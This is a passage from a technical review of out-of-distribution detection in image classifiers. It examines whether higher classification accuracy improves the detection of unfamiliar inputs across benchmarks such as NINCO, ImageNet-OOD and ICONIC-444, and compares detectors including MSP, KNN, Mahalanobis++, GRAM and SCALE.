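Krumpl and colleagues extended their test to four vision transformers (ViTs) of the same size, each trained with a different recipe. All were trained only on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, so none had seen labelled examples of the unknown classes. The ViTs were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. Distance-based and statistical scores still worked fairly well, while methods that reshape activations, such as ReAct, did much worse.

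Krumpl and colleagues connect this with the hypothesis in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an enlarged version of the common test suite, that researchers have implicitly tuned their detectors to convolutional networks. If so, a transformer may score low because it is poorly matched to the detector, not because its features lack useful information. Four networks are too few to establish a trend among transformers, but they show that a newer architecture can be more accurate without being better at detection.

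Transformers had done much better in results from 2021 and 2022, but their pretraining data had often included some of the unknown classes. To avoid this overlap, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested a pretrained ViT on handwritten digits and house numbers, with six classes known and four unknown. With MSP as the score, the ViT did worse than methods trained from scratch. The advantage of transformers may therefore depend on the unknown images resembling the pretraining data.

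The choice of detection score matters for transformers too. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares scores on a single ViT across four sets of unknown images. The average AUROC was 89.4% with MSP, 94.6% with MLS and 94.9% with the energy score. A study that used only MSP would have underrated this network's detection by about five points, even though its accuracy is the same whichever score is used.

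Wang and colleagues also plotted three versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The version in which they trained only a new final layer on CLIP's fixed features showed the same relation between accuracy and AUROC as the other networks. The version that classified pictures without further training and the fully fine-tuned version did not. All three start from the same pretrained model, so the way developers adapt a model can determine whether its accuracy predicts how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs.

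These results don't isolate the effect of model size. Krumpl and colleagues used ResNet-50 to exclude that effect, and their transformers differ from the ResNets in design as well as capacity. In Galil and colleagues' larger sample, model size predicted detection performance less well than accuracy did.

### Reconciling the results with those of 2022

The disagreement partly reflects where the extra accuracy came from. Vaze and colleagues started with an undertrained network and improved it mainly through longer training and stronger augmentation. Those changes also did little harm in the later study. The ResNet-50 trained with RandAugment, the augmentation that Vaze and colleagues chose, had 77.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 88.8%, almost the same as the ordinary network. It was no better at detection, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from making a poor classifier reasonably good.

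Their ImageNet comparison varied accuracy in another way, by changing the depth of the network. Galil and colleagues varied architecture, size, pretraining and recipe all at once. A deeper or better pretrained network may learn richer features, which would help with both classification and detection, whereas mixing can raise accuracy while shrinking the features. If the networks in a sample differ mainly in architecture, accuracy and detection can therefore be positively correlated even if some of the recipes harm detection.

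The narrower range of accuracy in the later study cannot explain the reversal. Above the baseline, the ResNet-50 networks span less than five points of accuracy. A range that narrow normally weakens a correlation, but it does not turn a steady upward trend into a clear downward one. Unusual detectors are not solely responsible either, because MLS, the score that Vaze and colleagues recommended, also got much worse with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2.

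TorchVision 2's poor result is weak evidence against label smoothing, although it seems to be the sharpest contradiction of earlier findings. Label smoothing raised the AUROC of the TinyImageNet baseline by 4.6 points in 2022. TorchVision 2 includes label smoothing and is the worst detector among the improved recipes, but it also includes CutMix, which by itself caused most of the same drop in MLS performance.

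The type of unknown image may explain much of the rest. Label smoothing and MixUp both soften the training labels. Wang and colleagues found that MixUp hurt detection of outside datasets but not of held-out classes. The TinyImageNet test used held-out classes. If the smoothing in that test was as strong as the reported value of 0.9 implies, the loss was lowest when the correct logit exceeded the others by only about 1.2. Detection still improved, so a narrow range of logits need not be harmful when the unknown images come from the same collection as the known ones.

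Label smoothing alone can still worsen out-of-distribution detection, as Xiong and colleagues found on ImageNet classes. Their experiment and the TinyImageNet one used different networks, numbers of classes and smoothing strengths, and any of these differences could determine whether label smoothing helps.

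## Does the link depend on what kind of unfamiliar input is shown?

A bird species missing from the training data may differ from a known one only in the shape of its bill, whereas random noise looks nothing like a bird. Both count as out-of-distribution inputs, and average detection scores often combine them. A classifier has to pick up details such as bill shape to tell known species apart, and those details should also help it detect new species. There is less reason to expect them to help it detect noise.

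### New classes graded by similarity

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test detection of new classes while controlling how closely they resemble the known ones. Its largest part uses ImageNet, whose classes are arranged in a tree of meanings, from "elephant" up through "mammal" to "animal". For every candidate class outside the standard 1,000, they added up the number of steps along the tree to each known class. They sorted the candidates by this total and chose 1,000 distant classes for the Easy set and 1,000 close ones for the Hard set.

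Three smaller parts each cover a single kind of object:

- **Birds.** The photographs come with labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. An unknown species is hard if its attributes closely match those of any one known species.
- **Cars.** Each class name gives a make, model, body type and year. A car is hard if it differs from a known one only in year or body type, and easy if it shares only the make.
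- **Aircraft.** A variant is easy if no known aircraft has the same manufacturer, and harder if a known one shares its manufacturer or family.

Limiting each part to one kind of object makes it clearer what counts as new. If a classifier is trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats, the training data doesn't determine whether a poodle is a new class or just another dog. Training on 100 bird species leaves little doubt that species is the distinction that matters.

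MLS and ARPL performed almost equally well on ImageNet. The MLS baseline had 78.8% accuracy there, with an AUROC of 78.7% on the Easy set and 72.8% on the Hard set. On aircraft, as on birds, ARPL did worse than MLS. It scored 87.0% on the easy aircraft variants, compared with 90.7% for MLS, and 77.7% on the harder ones, compared with 82.3%. On cars, ARPL had a small lead in OSCR, the measure that also requires correct labels.

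The similarity of the unknown classes to the known ones mattered much more than their number. Moving from the Easy to the Hard set lowered both methods' scores by five or six points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered scores by only about 0.6. The older openness measure depends only on the number of classes, so it misses most of what makes a test difficult.

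Across architectures, accuracy predicted detection better on the Hard set than on the Easy one, as we would expect if accurate classifiers are mainly better at fine distinctions. Galil and colleagues found the opposite, a weaker link at the highest difficulty levels, but they defined difficulty by each model's confidence rather than by meaning. Both studies also have a problem with their test images.

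### Known objects among the "unknown" images

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein of the University of Tübingen inspected 400 random images from each of the common sets of supposedly unknown images used to test ImageNet classifiers. They report how many showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes.

| Test set | Images showing a known class (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
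| Species | 57.0 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | 53.4 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | 41.6 |
| Benchmark of Galil and colleagues | 38.2 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Some of this contamination comes from the class lists. For example, the Semantic Shift Benchmark treats "rainbow lorikeet" as unknown, although "lorikeet" is a known class. In other cases, a known object appears in the picture alongside the unknown one, such as a plate beside a table knife.

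Some test images meant to be unfamiliar contain known classes, and this contamination puts better classifiers at a disadvantage. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a roadside pole, a known class, and the benchmark counted this as a detection error. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and was marked correct for flagging the image as unfamiliar. Such scoring errors can hide a real link between accuracy and detection.

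An ideal detector would score every truly unfamiliar image below every known one, and would treat a picture containing a known object like any other known picture. On the Easy set, where 53.4% of the images contain a known object, its AUROC would be 46.6% × 100% + 53.4% × 50% = 73.3%. The MLS baseline reaches 78.7%. It must have scored many of the contaminated images below ordinary ImageNet pictures, perhaps because the known object was small or partly hidden, which raised its AUROC. On the Hard set, the ideal detector would reach 79.2%. The weaker correlation on the Easy set may therefore reflect its heavier contamination rather than the greater distance of its classes.

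Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image for known objects. On this cleaner test, the link to accuracy depended on the detection score. With MSP, the share of unknown images that a model accepted fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. With the best detector for each model, the linear relation disappeared, and all the models trained only on the standard ImageNet classes performed about equally well.

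Most models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K did better than that. One of them, a BiT network with only about 82% accuracy, beat every model without extra pretraining when combined with ViM, a detector that uses both features and logits. Five models with other kinds of pretraining were among the most accurate in the study but surprisingly poor at detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in detection between unknown classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that don't. This makes prior exposure to the unknown classes a less convincing explanation for the benefit of ImageNet-21K and for the success of pretrained transformers in earlier studies.

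### New classes and new appearances

Most NINCO images come from sources other than ImageNet, so a detector might respond to a difference in photographic style rather than to the new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove this clue by taking all their unknown images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as the standard ImageNet. They dropped the known classes along with their broader and narrower categories. They also dropped all living things, because categories such as "herbivore" contain pictures of known animals. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand to avoid pairs like viola and violin, which people can hardly tell apart in a photograph. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

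To test the opposite case, a familiar class with an unfamiliar appearance, they used existing collections of sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs of ImageNet classes. They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows average AUROC for six of the detectors. In the last column, sketches of known classes are the known inputs and ImageNet-OOD photographs are the unknown ones.

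| Detector | OpenImage-O as unknown (%) | ImageNet-OOD as unknown (%) | Known sketches vs ImageNet-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| MLS | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another collection, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B was slightly behind MSP, and no detector beat MSP by more than 0.9 points. The difference in style may explain much of this contrast, although the two test sets also cover different classes. The last column gives more direct evidence. Every value is below 50%, so the detectors tended to score a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of a new one, though MSP did this least often.

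Even a small change in an image's appearance can have a large effect on how familiar a detector ranks it. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The network still labelled it correctly, with 98% confidence. ViM and ReAct had ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but they ranked the zoomed version above only about 61%.

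They also applied the detectors to networks with random weights, for which no class is familiar. The AUROC was close to 50% for ImageNet-OOD, as expected by chance. But the detectors scored blurred images as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy images as more familiar. The detectors therefore respond to some low-level changes even before the network is trained, and those responses cannot depend on accuracy.

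This may help explain an odd result from Vaze and colleagues. Using MLS, their CIFAR-100 classifier detected Gaussian noise less well than CIFAR-10 images (AUROC of 73.5% versus 77.7%), even though noise looks like none of the known classes. They took this as evidence that detecting new classes and detecting low-level shifts may require different, possibly unrelated, solutions.

Another result in the same experiment suggests that the two problems overlap. A stronger pretrained network improved detection by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 images, 5.6 on house numbers and 5.4 on noise, so its advantage was not limited to detecting new classes. This is weak evidence, because the experiment compared only two networks and they differed in architecture as well as training.

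Results on simple artificial images depend heavily on the detection score. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 tests from such images, including plain black images and stripes, partly because a faulty or covered camera could produce similar pictures. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image as familiar, while MSP accepted none of them. But MSP accepted 60.5% of the images with horizontal stripes. Pretraining the network on ImageNet-21K reduced that to 13.5%, but the Mahalanobis detector still accepted every black, white and grey image.

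Detection may conflict with good classification under covariate shift, where an image's appearance changes but its class does not. Developers want a dog in a noisy photograph to be classified as a dog, so they choose architectures and augmentations that make predictions insensitive to such changes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using the same predictions to flag these changes works directly against that aim. If they are right, more accurate classifiers could be worse at detecting covariate shift, because a classifier that recognizes the dog despite the noise may be about as confident as it would be with a clean photograph.

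### Industrial sorting, defects and road hazards

A sorting machine in a food factory has to recognise products and reject everything else. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, used a prototype of such a machine to photograph small objects in free fall against a uniform blue background. Their dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, mostly foods. In one task, seven almond-related classes are known, and the unknown images have four degrees of unfamiliarity:

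- near-OOD images show other foods
- far-OOD images show non-food items such as glass and cigarette butts
- extreme-OOD images come from general photograph collections, including ImageNet
- synthetic images include noise and plain colours.

To test the link with accuracy, Krumpl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on smaller and smaller shares of the almond data, keeping the test images fixed. They averaged the results over three training runs and all their detectors. As the training data shrank, accuracy fell steadily and detection got worse. Detection worsened most for near-OOD and far-OOD images. For extreme and synthetic images, it declined significantly only after much larger cuts to the training data.

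This fits the idea that features for telling almonds apart also help to distinguish almonds from other small objects, but are hardly necessary for rejecting a landscape. The result is better evidence than a comparison of architectures because only the amount of data changed. But training on less data worsens both the features and the accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two affects detection.

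High accuracy also did not guarantee good detection. A ResNet and a small transformer each averaged between 93% and 96% accuracy across the dataset's four tasks. Yet when the threshold accepted 95% of known images, MSP also accepted more than half of each kind of unknown image.

| Detector | Near-OOD accepted (%) | Far-OOD accepted (%) | Extreme-OOD accepted (%) | Synthetic accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
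| MSP | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 | 62.4 |
| MLS | 59.1 | 48.6 | 55.0 | 54.2 |
| KNN | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| GRAM | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

GRAM rejected nearly all the extreme and synthetic images on the same networks. Those images were clearly distinguishable from familiar ones, but not by the classifier's confidence. Near-OOD images remained difficult for every detector.

Larger networks didn't reliably help either. On the almond task, a vision transformer with about 87 million parameters had an average AUROC of 76.2% with MSP, compared with 86.6% for one with 22 million. With GRAM, both reached about 97%.

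ICONIC-444 also includes 53 classes of deliberately damaged items, such as pasta with drilled holes. The largest task uses 324 kinds of undamaged food as known classes and includes damaged food in its near-OOD set. The published averages combine damaged food with other unknown foods, so they don't show how well accurate classifiers detect damaged food alone.

In factory inspection, the task is usually to separate good examples of a product from defective ones, as in the standard datasets MVTec AD and VisA. The detector doesn't have to sort the good examples into classes, so there is no closed-set accuracy to compare with detection. One could instead use the ImageNet accuracy of the pretrained network (the backbone) that supplies the features, but features that distinguish dog breeds may not capture a scratch, which is a flaw in a known product rather than a new kind of object.

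In road scenes, a hazard detector has to mark the part of the picture that contains an unknown obstacle, even when the rest is full of familiar cars and buildings. A score for the whole image can be high because of those cars. Results from ImageNet classification and food sorting therefore cannot show whether a backbone with higher ImageNet accuracy finds defects or road hazards better. Testing that would require running the same defect or hazard detector with many backbones, preferably ones with similar pretraining data.

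### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that using a classifier's logits or features to detect unfamiliar inputs is misconceived, whatever the test set, because neither shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. Logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training.

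A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was tested with dogs as the unknown class. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. To separate cats from vehicles, the network only needed features that dogs also have, so it could label every airplane, cat and truck correctly without learning how cats differ from dogs.

The same can happen with many more classes. On NINCO, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector accepted 98% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which models often mistook for sea lions. Yet a transformer trained on the ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of these pictures correctly. So the photographs do show how fur seals differ from sea lions, but a network doesn't need to learn this difference to predict the standard ImageNet labels.

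To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, then tested it on new examples from both groups. Ordinary detectors don't see the unknown images in advance. Li and colleagues call the gap between this classifier's AUROC and a perfect score irreducible. For ImageNet-OOD, the gap was still above five points with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. The gap shrank very slowly as models got larger.

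Real detectors did much worse than this linear classifier, partly because they lacked information about which features to use. Choosing the most useful directions in feature space with hindsight for each unknown dataset improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and plants. Better features can therefore only partly improve detection, because the best way to use them depends on the unknown inputs.

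"Irreducible" is too strong for the shortfall, because the test covers only linear combinations of the final features. A detector that uses earlier layers, as GRAM does, could have information that this test leaves out. Another of their examples may also be contaminated. They found that logit-based scores were no better than chance on a class of striped textures, and attributed this to misplaced confidence. But Bitterwolf and colleagues note that images in this class often show zebras, which are a known class, so some of that confidence may be correct.

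Accuracy cannot guarantee detection, but the two can still be correlated in practice because some features learned for the known classes also help to distinguish new ones. How much these features help depends on whether the new class differs from the known ones in ways that were also useful for predicting the training labels.

### Failure detection as a rival target

If a classifier correctly labels a sketch of a dog, flagging the sketch as unfamiliar may do more harm than good. For this reason, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most research on OOD detection has the wrong target. Papers typically justify a detector as a way to prevent silent errors, but then test whether it can identify images from another dataset.

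They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The evaluator accepts images one at a time, starting with the most confident prediction, and records the share of accepted images with wrong labels after each step. AURC is the average of these error rates, so lower is better.

Suppose a classifier labels five images and gets one wrong. We add the images one at a time, from most to least confident, and compute the error rate after each. If the mistake has the lowest confidence, the error rate is zero until the last image, when it becomes 20%, and the average is 4%. If the mistake has the highest confidence, the average is 46%. With two mistakes, ranked fourth and fifth, the average is 13%, even though the ranking is perfect.

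AURC therefore improves with accuracy by design, so a correlation between the two would be expected. Jaeger and colleagues also describe a different weakness in AUROC for failure detection. A method that makes the classifier less accurate can score higher if the added mistakes are easy to spot. To test detection of new classes, they propose leaving out images from known classes that the classifier mislabels. That would also remove the purely arithmetic part of the link between accuracy and detection.

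New-class detection is still useful, for example in a system that collects examples of new categories to learn later. But the choice of target can change which detector looks best. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields on new classes, corrupted images and other shifts, and a simple softmax baseline performed best overall. Yang and colleagues likewise found that MSP beat MLS at failure detection on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, by 86.9% to 84.1%, although MLS was 0.7 points ahead at detecting new classes.

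MLS and MSP ranked the new-class images almost identically. MLS looked slightly better at detecting new classes because it gave higher scores to known-class images that the classifier had mislabelled, and so accepted more of the classifier's mistakes.

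## Which detection methods help when accuracy is held fixed?

The strictest way to hold accuracy fixed is to compare two post-hoc detectors on the same classifier. Another is to run one detector on many classifiers and check whether its AUROC correlates with their accuracy. If the correlation is low, making classifiers more accurate does little for that detector. A regression can also estimate how much a method outperforms a baseline at equal accuracy.

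A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, as an invented example shows.

| Classifier accuracy (%) | AUROC, MSP (%) | AUROC, detector A (%) | AUROC, detector B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 | 85 | 86 |
| 75 | 84 | 89 | 86 |
| 80 | 88 | 93 | 86 |

Detector A's AUROC is five points higher than MSP's on every classifier, but it rises with accuracy exactly as MSP's does, with a correlation of 1. Detector B's AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy, but it is lower than MSP's on the most accurate classifier. A low correlation with accuracy therefore doesn't show that a detector is good, since one that guessed at random would also have a low correlation.

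The regression can take this form:

AUROC = α + β × accuracy + γ × method

Here "method" is 1 for the new method and 0 for the baseline, β is the gain per point of accuracy, and γ is the gain at equal accuracy. For detector A, β is 0.8 and γ is 5. When both detectors run on the same classifiers, γ is the average fixed-model gain. The regression is more useful for training-based methods, which also change the classifier. If such a method raised accuracy from 70% to 75% and AUROC from 80% to 86%, then with β at 0.8 the extra accuracy would account for four of the six points.

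### Distances and patterns in the features

The nearest-neighbour detector, KNN, compares an image directly with the training images. In the version in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), it works as follows:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training image and scale it to length 1.
2. Do the same for the new image.
3. Sort the training vectors by their distance from the new one.
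4. Take the distance to the k-th nearest, and flag the image if that distance is too large.

KNN uses the k-th nearest neighbour so that one stray training image can't make an unfamiliar input look familiar. It makes no assumption about how the features are distributed, but it has to store the training features.

The Mahalanobis detector stores only a summary. It computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around the class averages. For an image with features Φ(x), the distance to a class and the final score are:

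distance(x, c) = (Φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Φ(x) − μ_c)

score(x) = −min_c distance(x, c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where known images vary little. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 adds 0.25 to the distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 4, and 16 for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5.

This method assumes that each class's features follow a normal distribution and that all classes spread in the same way. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that many networks violate both assumptions, because the length of the feature vector varies far more than a normal distribution would allow. In the transformer SwinV2-B, the detector scored images with short feature vectors as in-distribution whether or not they belonged to a known class. MLS tends to score such images as out-of-distribution, since short feature vectors usually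 produce small logits. Plain-coloured images activate the network weakly and so have short feature vectors, which is why the Mahalanobis detector can score a completely black picture as in-distribution.

Mahalanobis++, Müller and Hein's remedy, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the score. On NINCO, the test set checked by hand for known objects, this lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. The ordinary detector accepted more than 10% of the images in 10 of the 17 artificial-image tests, while Mahalanobis++ did so in none.

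GRAM also uses earlier layers. Each layer has many channels, each recording where a pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, occurs in the image. Multiplying two channels position by position and adding up the results measures how strongly their patterns occur together. The Gram matrix lists this number for every pair of channels. GRAM stores the range of these values for the training images of each class, then measures how far a new image's values fall outside the range for its predicted class. It can flag an unusual combination of textures even if the classifier is confident about the label.

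### Reshaping the activations

ReAct, ASH and SCALE first change the feature vector and then compute an output-based score, usually the energy score. The numbers in the vector are called activations. ReAct caps the largest ones.

ASH and SCALE use a factor that depends on the image. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, define it through the ratio

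r = sum of all activations / sum of the activations above the p-th percentile

The version of ASH they study, ASH-S, sets the activations below the percentile to zero and multiplies the rest by exp(r). SCALE multiplies all the activations by exp(r) without setting any to zero.

Suppose a known image has activations (6, 5, 3, 2), an unknown one has (10, 4, 1, 1), and the percentile separates the top two from the bottom two. Both sets add up to 16, so the ratio of the total to the sum of the top two is 16/11 for the known image and 16/14 for the unknown one. SCALE therefore multiplies their features by 4.3 and 3.1. The known image's features are scaled up more because its activity is spread more evenly.

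Xu and colleagues found this difference between ImageNet pictures and unfamiliar ones in a ResNet-50. They also tested ASH's two steps separately. Scaling alone improved AUROC as the percentile rose to 85. Removing activations alone lowered AUROC, so ASH had worked despite the step that made its features sparse.

Removing or capping activations can also change the predicted label. When Xu and colleagues took the label from the altered features, ReAct lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 75.6% and ASH-S lowered it to 75.5%, while SCALE left it unchanged. A developer can avoid the loss by taking the label from the original features and using the altered ones only for detection. *AdaSCALE* (2025) extends SCALE by adjusting the scaling according to an estimate of how unfamiliar each image is.

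### Gains on one fixed network

Both editions of the OpenOOD suite compare such detectors on a single ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the table, the 2022 results come from Yang and colleagues, and the later ones come from *OpenOOD v1.5*. The exceptions are ASH-S and SCALE, which Xu and colleagues tested under the same protocol. All figures are AUROC percentages.

| Detector | 2022, near-OOD | 2022, far-OOD | v1.5, near-OOD | v1.5, far-OOD |
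|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69.3 | 86.2 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| MLS | 73.6 | 92.3 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| KNN | 80.8 | 98.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 68.3 | 94.0 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| ReAct | 79.3 | 95.2 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH-S | – | – | 79.6 | 96.5 |
| SCALE | – | – | 81.4 | 96.5 |

SCALE beats MLS by 4.9 points on near-OOD images and 7.0 on far-OOD images without any change in accuracy.

On near-OOD images, KNN was 7.2 points ahead of MLS in the 2022 edition but 5.4 points behind in v1.5, probably mainly because the test images changed. In 2022, the near-OOD group included plants from iNaturalist and photographs from OpenImage-O, both of which v1.5 counts as far-OOD. It also included ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to fool a ResNet-50, which puts MSP and MLS at a disadvantage. The v1.5 near-OOD group consists of NINCO and the Hard set of Vaze and colleagues, whose classes are more like the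 known ones. KNN's 2022 lead was therefore mostly on images that the field now considers easy.

GRAM also scores poorly in v1.5, with an AUROC of 61.7% on near-OOD images, but this is weak evidence against the method. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation because it follows the original more closely and includes the intermediate layers.

The ranking changes again on small images. *OpenOOD v1.5* tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found that KNN reached 90.6% on near-OOD images, MSP 88.0% and ASH 75.3%. Yet Xu and colleagues, using a DenseNet trained on the same data, found that ASH-S beat MSP, 96.6% to 92.5%. Their unknown images were different and mostly far-OOD, but ASH also lost to MSP by 12 points on the far-OOD images in v1.5. Whether ASH helps may well depend on the network.

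### From one network to many

Krumpl and colleagues ranked 21 detectors on each of their 56 ResNet-50 networks and averaged the ranks. SCALE had the best average, 5.2, where 1 would mean first place on every network. GRAM averaged 6.5, and NNGuide, ASH and fDBD were also near the top. NNGuide combines neighbour distances with the classifier's outputs, while fDBD measures how far an image's features are from the boundaries at which the classifier would change its label.

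SCALE's lead is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval (4.1 to 6.2) overlaps GRAM's (5.8 to 7.2). SCALE is also much less consistent than GRAM. Like ASH and ReAct, it seems specialised to the ordinary ResNet-50, and it can be mediocre on networks trained differently. GRAM's average AUROC across the training recipes is only 1.7 points below its result on the ordinary network, and fDBD's is 2.2 points below. For unusually trained networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM.

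Müller and Hein tested more architectures, applying 16 detectors to 44 ImageNet classifiers and averaging FPR95 over the five test sets of *OpenOOD v1.5*. A lower FPR95 is better, and a random score would accept 95% of the unknown images.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | MSP (%) | ASH-S (%) | KNN (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | Mahalanobis++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 78.7 | 54.0 | 40.6 | 47.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
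| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 80.9 | 72.0 | 80.3 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 85.5 | 58.8 | 99.6 | 53.4 | 46.3 | 37.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, ImageNet-21K | 87.6 | 36.5 | 95.3 | 31.2 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21K | 85.8 | 40.2 | 94.5 | 50.6 | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet-21K | 87.1 | 43.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| Average of all 44 | 84.4 | 52.7 | 90.7 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

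ASH-S is barely better than chance on average, although it was the best of all 16 detectors on the first network. In Xu and colleagues' results for the ordinary ResNet-50, its FPR95 is about 35% over the same five test sets, compared with 57% for MSP. On the ResNet-50 with the newer recipe, the figures are 80% for ASH-S and 72% for MSP. With the same architecture, ASH-S has gone from 22 points better than MSP to eight points worse. Different percentile settings may explain part of this change, but they are unlikely to explain the near-random results on most of the transformers.

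Mahalanobis++ transfers much better. It improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis detector for 41 of the 44 networks and was the best detector for 30. Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers, including the ViT-L in the table. Both belong to a group whose feature lengths Müller and Hein found to be well behaved already, so normalisation had little to correct. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 by 7.6 points over all five test sets and by 10.9 points on NINCO alone.

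This makes Mahalanobis++ the strongest recent candidate for a gain that doesn't come from accuracy, and the 44 networks allow all three tests. It passes the fixed-model test, beating MSP by an average of 17.8 points. But like the hypothetical detector A, it fails the correlation test. Across the published figures, the correlation between accuracy and FPR95 is −0.76 for Mahalanobis++ and −0.71 for MSP, so Mahalanobis++ follows accuracy at least as closely as MSP does.

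At equal accuracy, Mahalanobis++ outperforms MSP for both weaker and stronger classifiers. In straight-line fits to the same figures, its advantage is about 19 points for a network with 80% accuracy and 17 points for one with 88%. To improve as much with MSP, a network would have to be about seven points more accurate.

Seven points is probably too low, because the line for MSP also includes the effect of pretraining. Of the two ConvNeXtV2-B networks, the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K is 2.1 points more accurate, and its FPR95 with MSP is 22 points lower, about four times the drop the fitted line predicts. Pretraining on more classes seems to help detection far more than the gain in accuracy would suggest, and the correlations for both detectors partly reflect this.

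These results don't show any detector to be both strong and unrelated to accuracy across architectures. GRAM comes closest on the ResNet-50 recipes, since mistakes on known images don't affect its AUROC and its performance barely falls for the most accurate networks. It is unknown whether this holds for transformers in general, because Müller and Hein did not include GRAM.

### Changing the training

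Xu and colleagues tested ISH, a training method based on SCALE, using ordinary training of the same length as a control. ISH trains an existing network for ten more epochs and gives more weight to images with a high SCALE factor when updating the final layer. With SCALE as the detector, ISH raised AUROC on near-OOD images from 81.4% to 84.0%, while ten more epochs of ordinary training raised it to 82.7%. The two retrained networks had almost the same accuracy, 76.7% and 76.8%, so about half of the improvement is specific to ISH.

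Augmentation can also improve detection more than its effect on accuracy would suggest. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.5 points. It raised near-OOD AUROC by a similar amount with MSP but by 4.0 points with ASH. Both detectors ran on the same two networks, so accuracy alone can't explain ASH's much larger gain. The features must have changed in a way that helps ASH.

Outlier exposure is a more direct approach. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual classification loss:

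total loss = average of −log p_y(x) over known images + λ × average of H(x′) over outliers

H(x′) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, K is the number of classes, and λ sets the weight of the outliers, which was 0.5 for images. H is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. With three classes, H is 1.10 for probabilities of one-third each and 3.08 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The network therefore learns to give one class a high probability for known images and all classes similar probabilities for outliers, so MSP can tell them apart.

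Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers in this way for ten epochs. For the CIFAR networks, they took the outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. The average AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. They chose λ to keep the effect on accuracy negligible.

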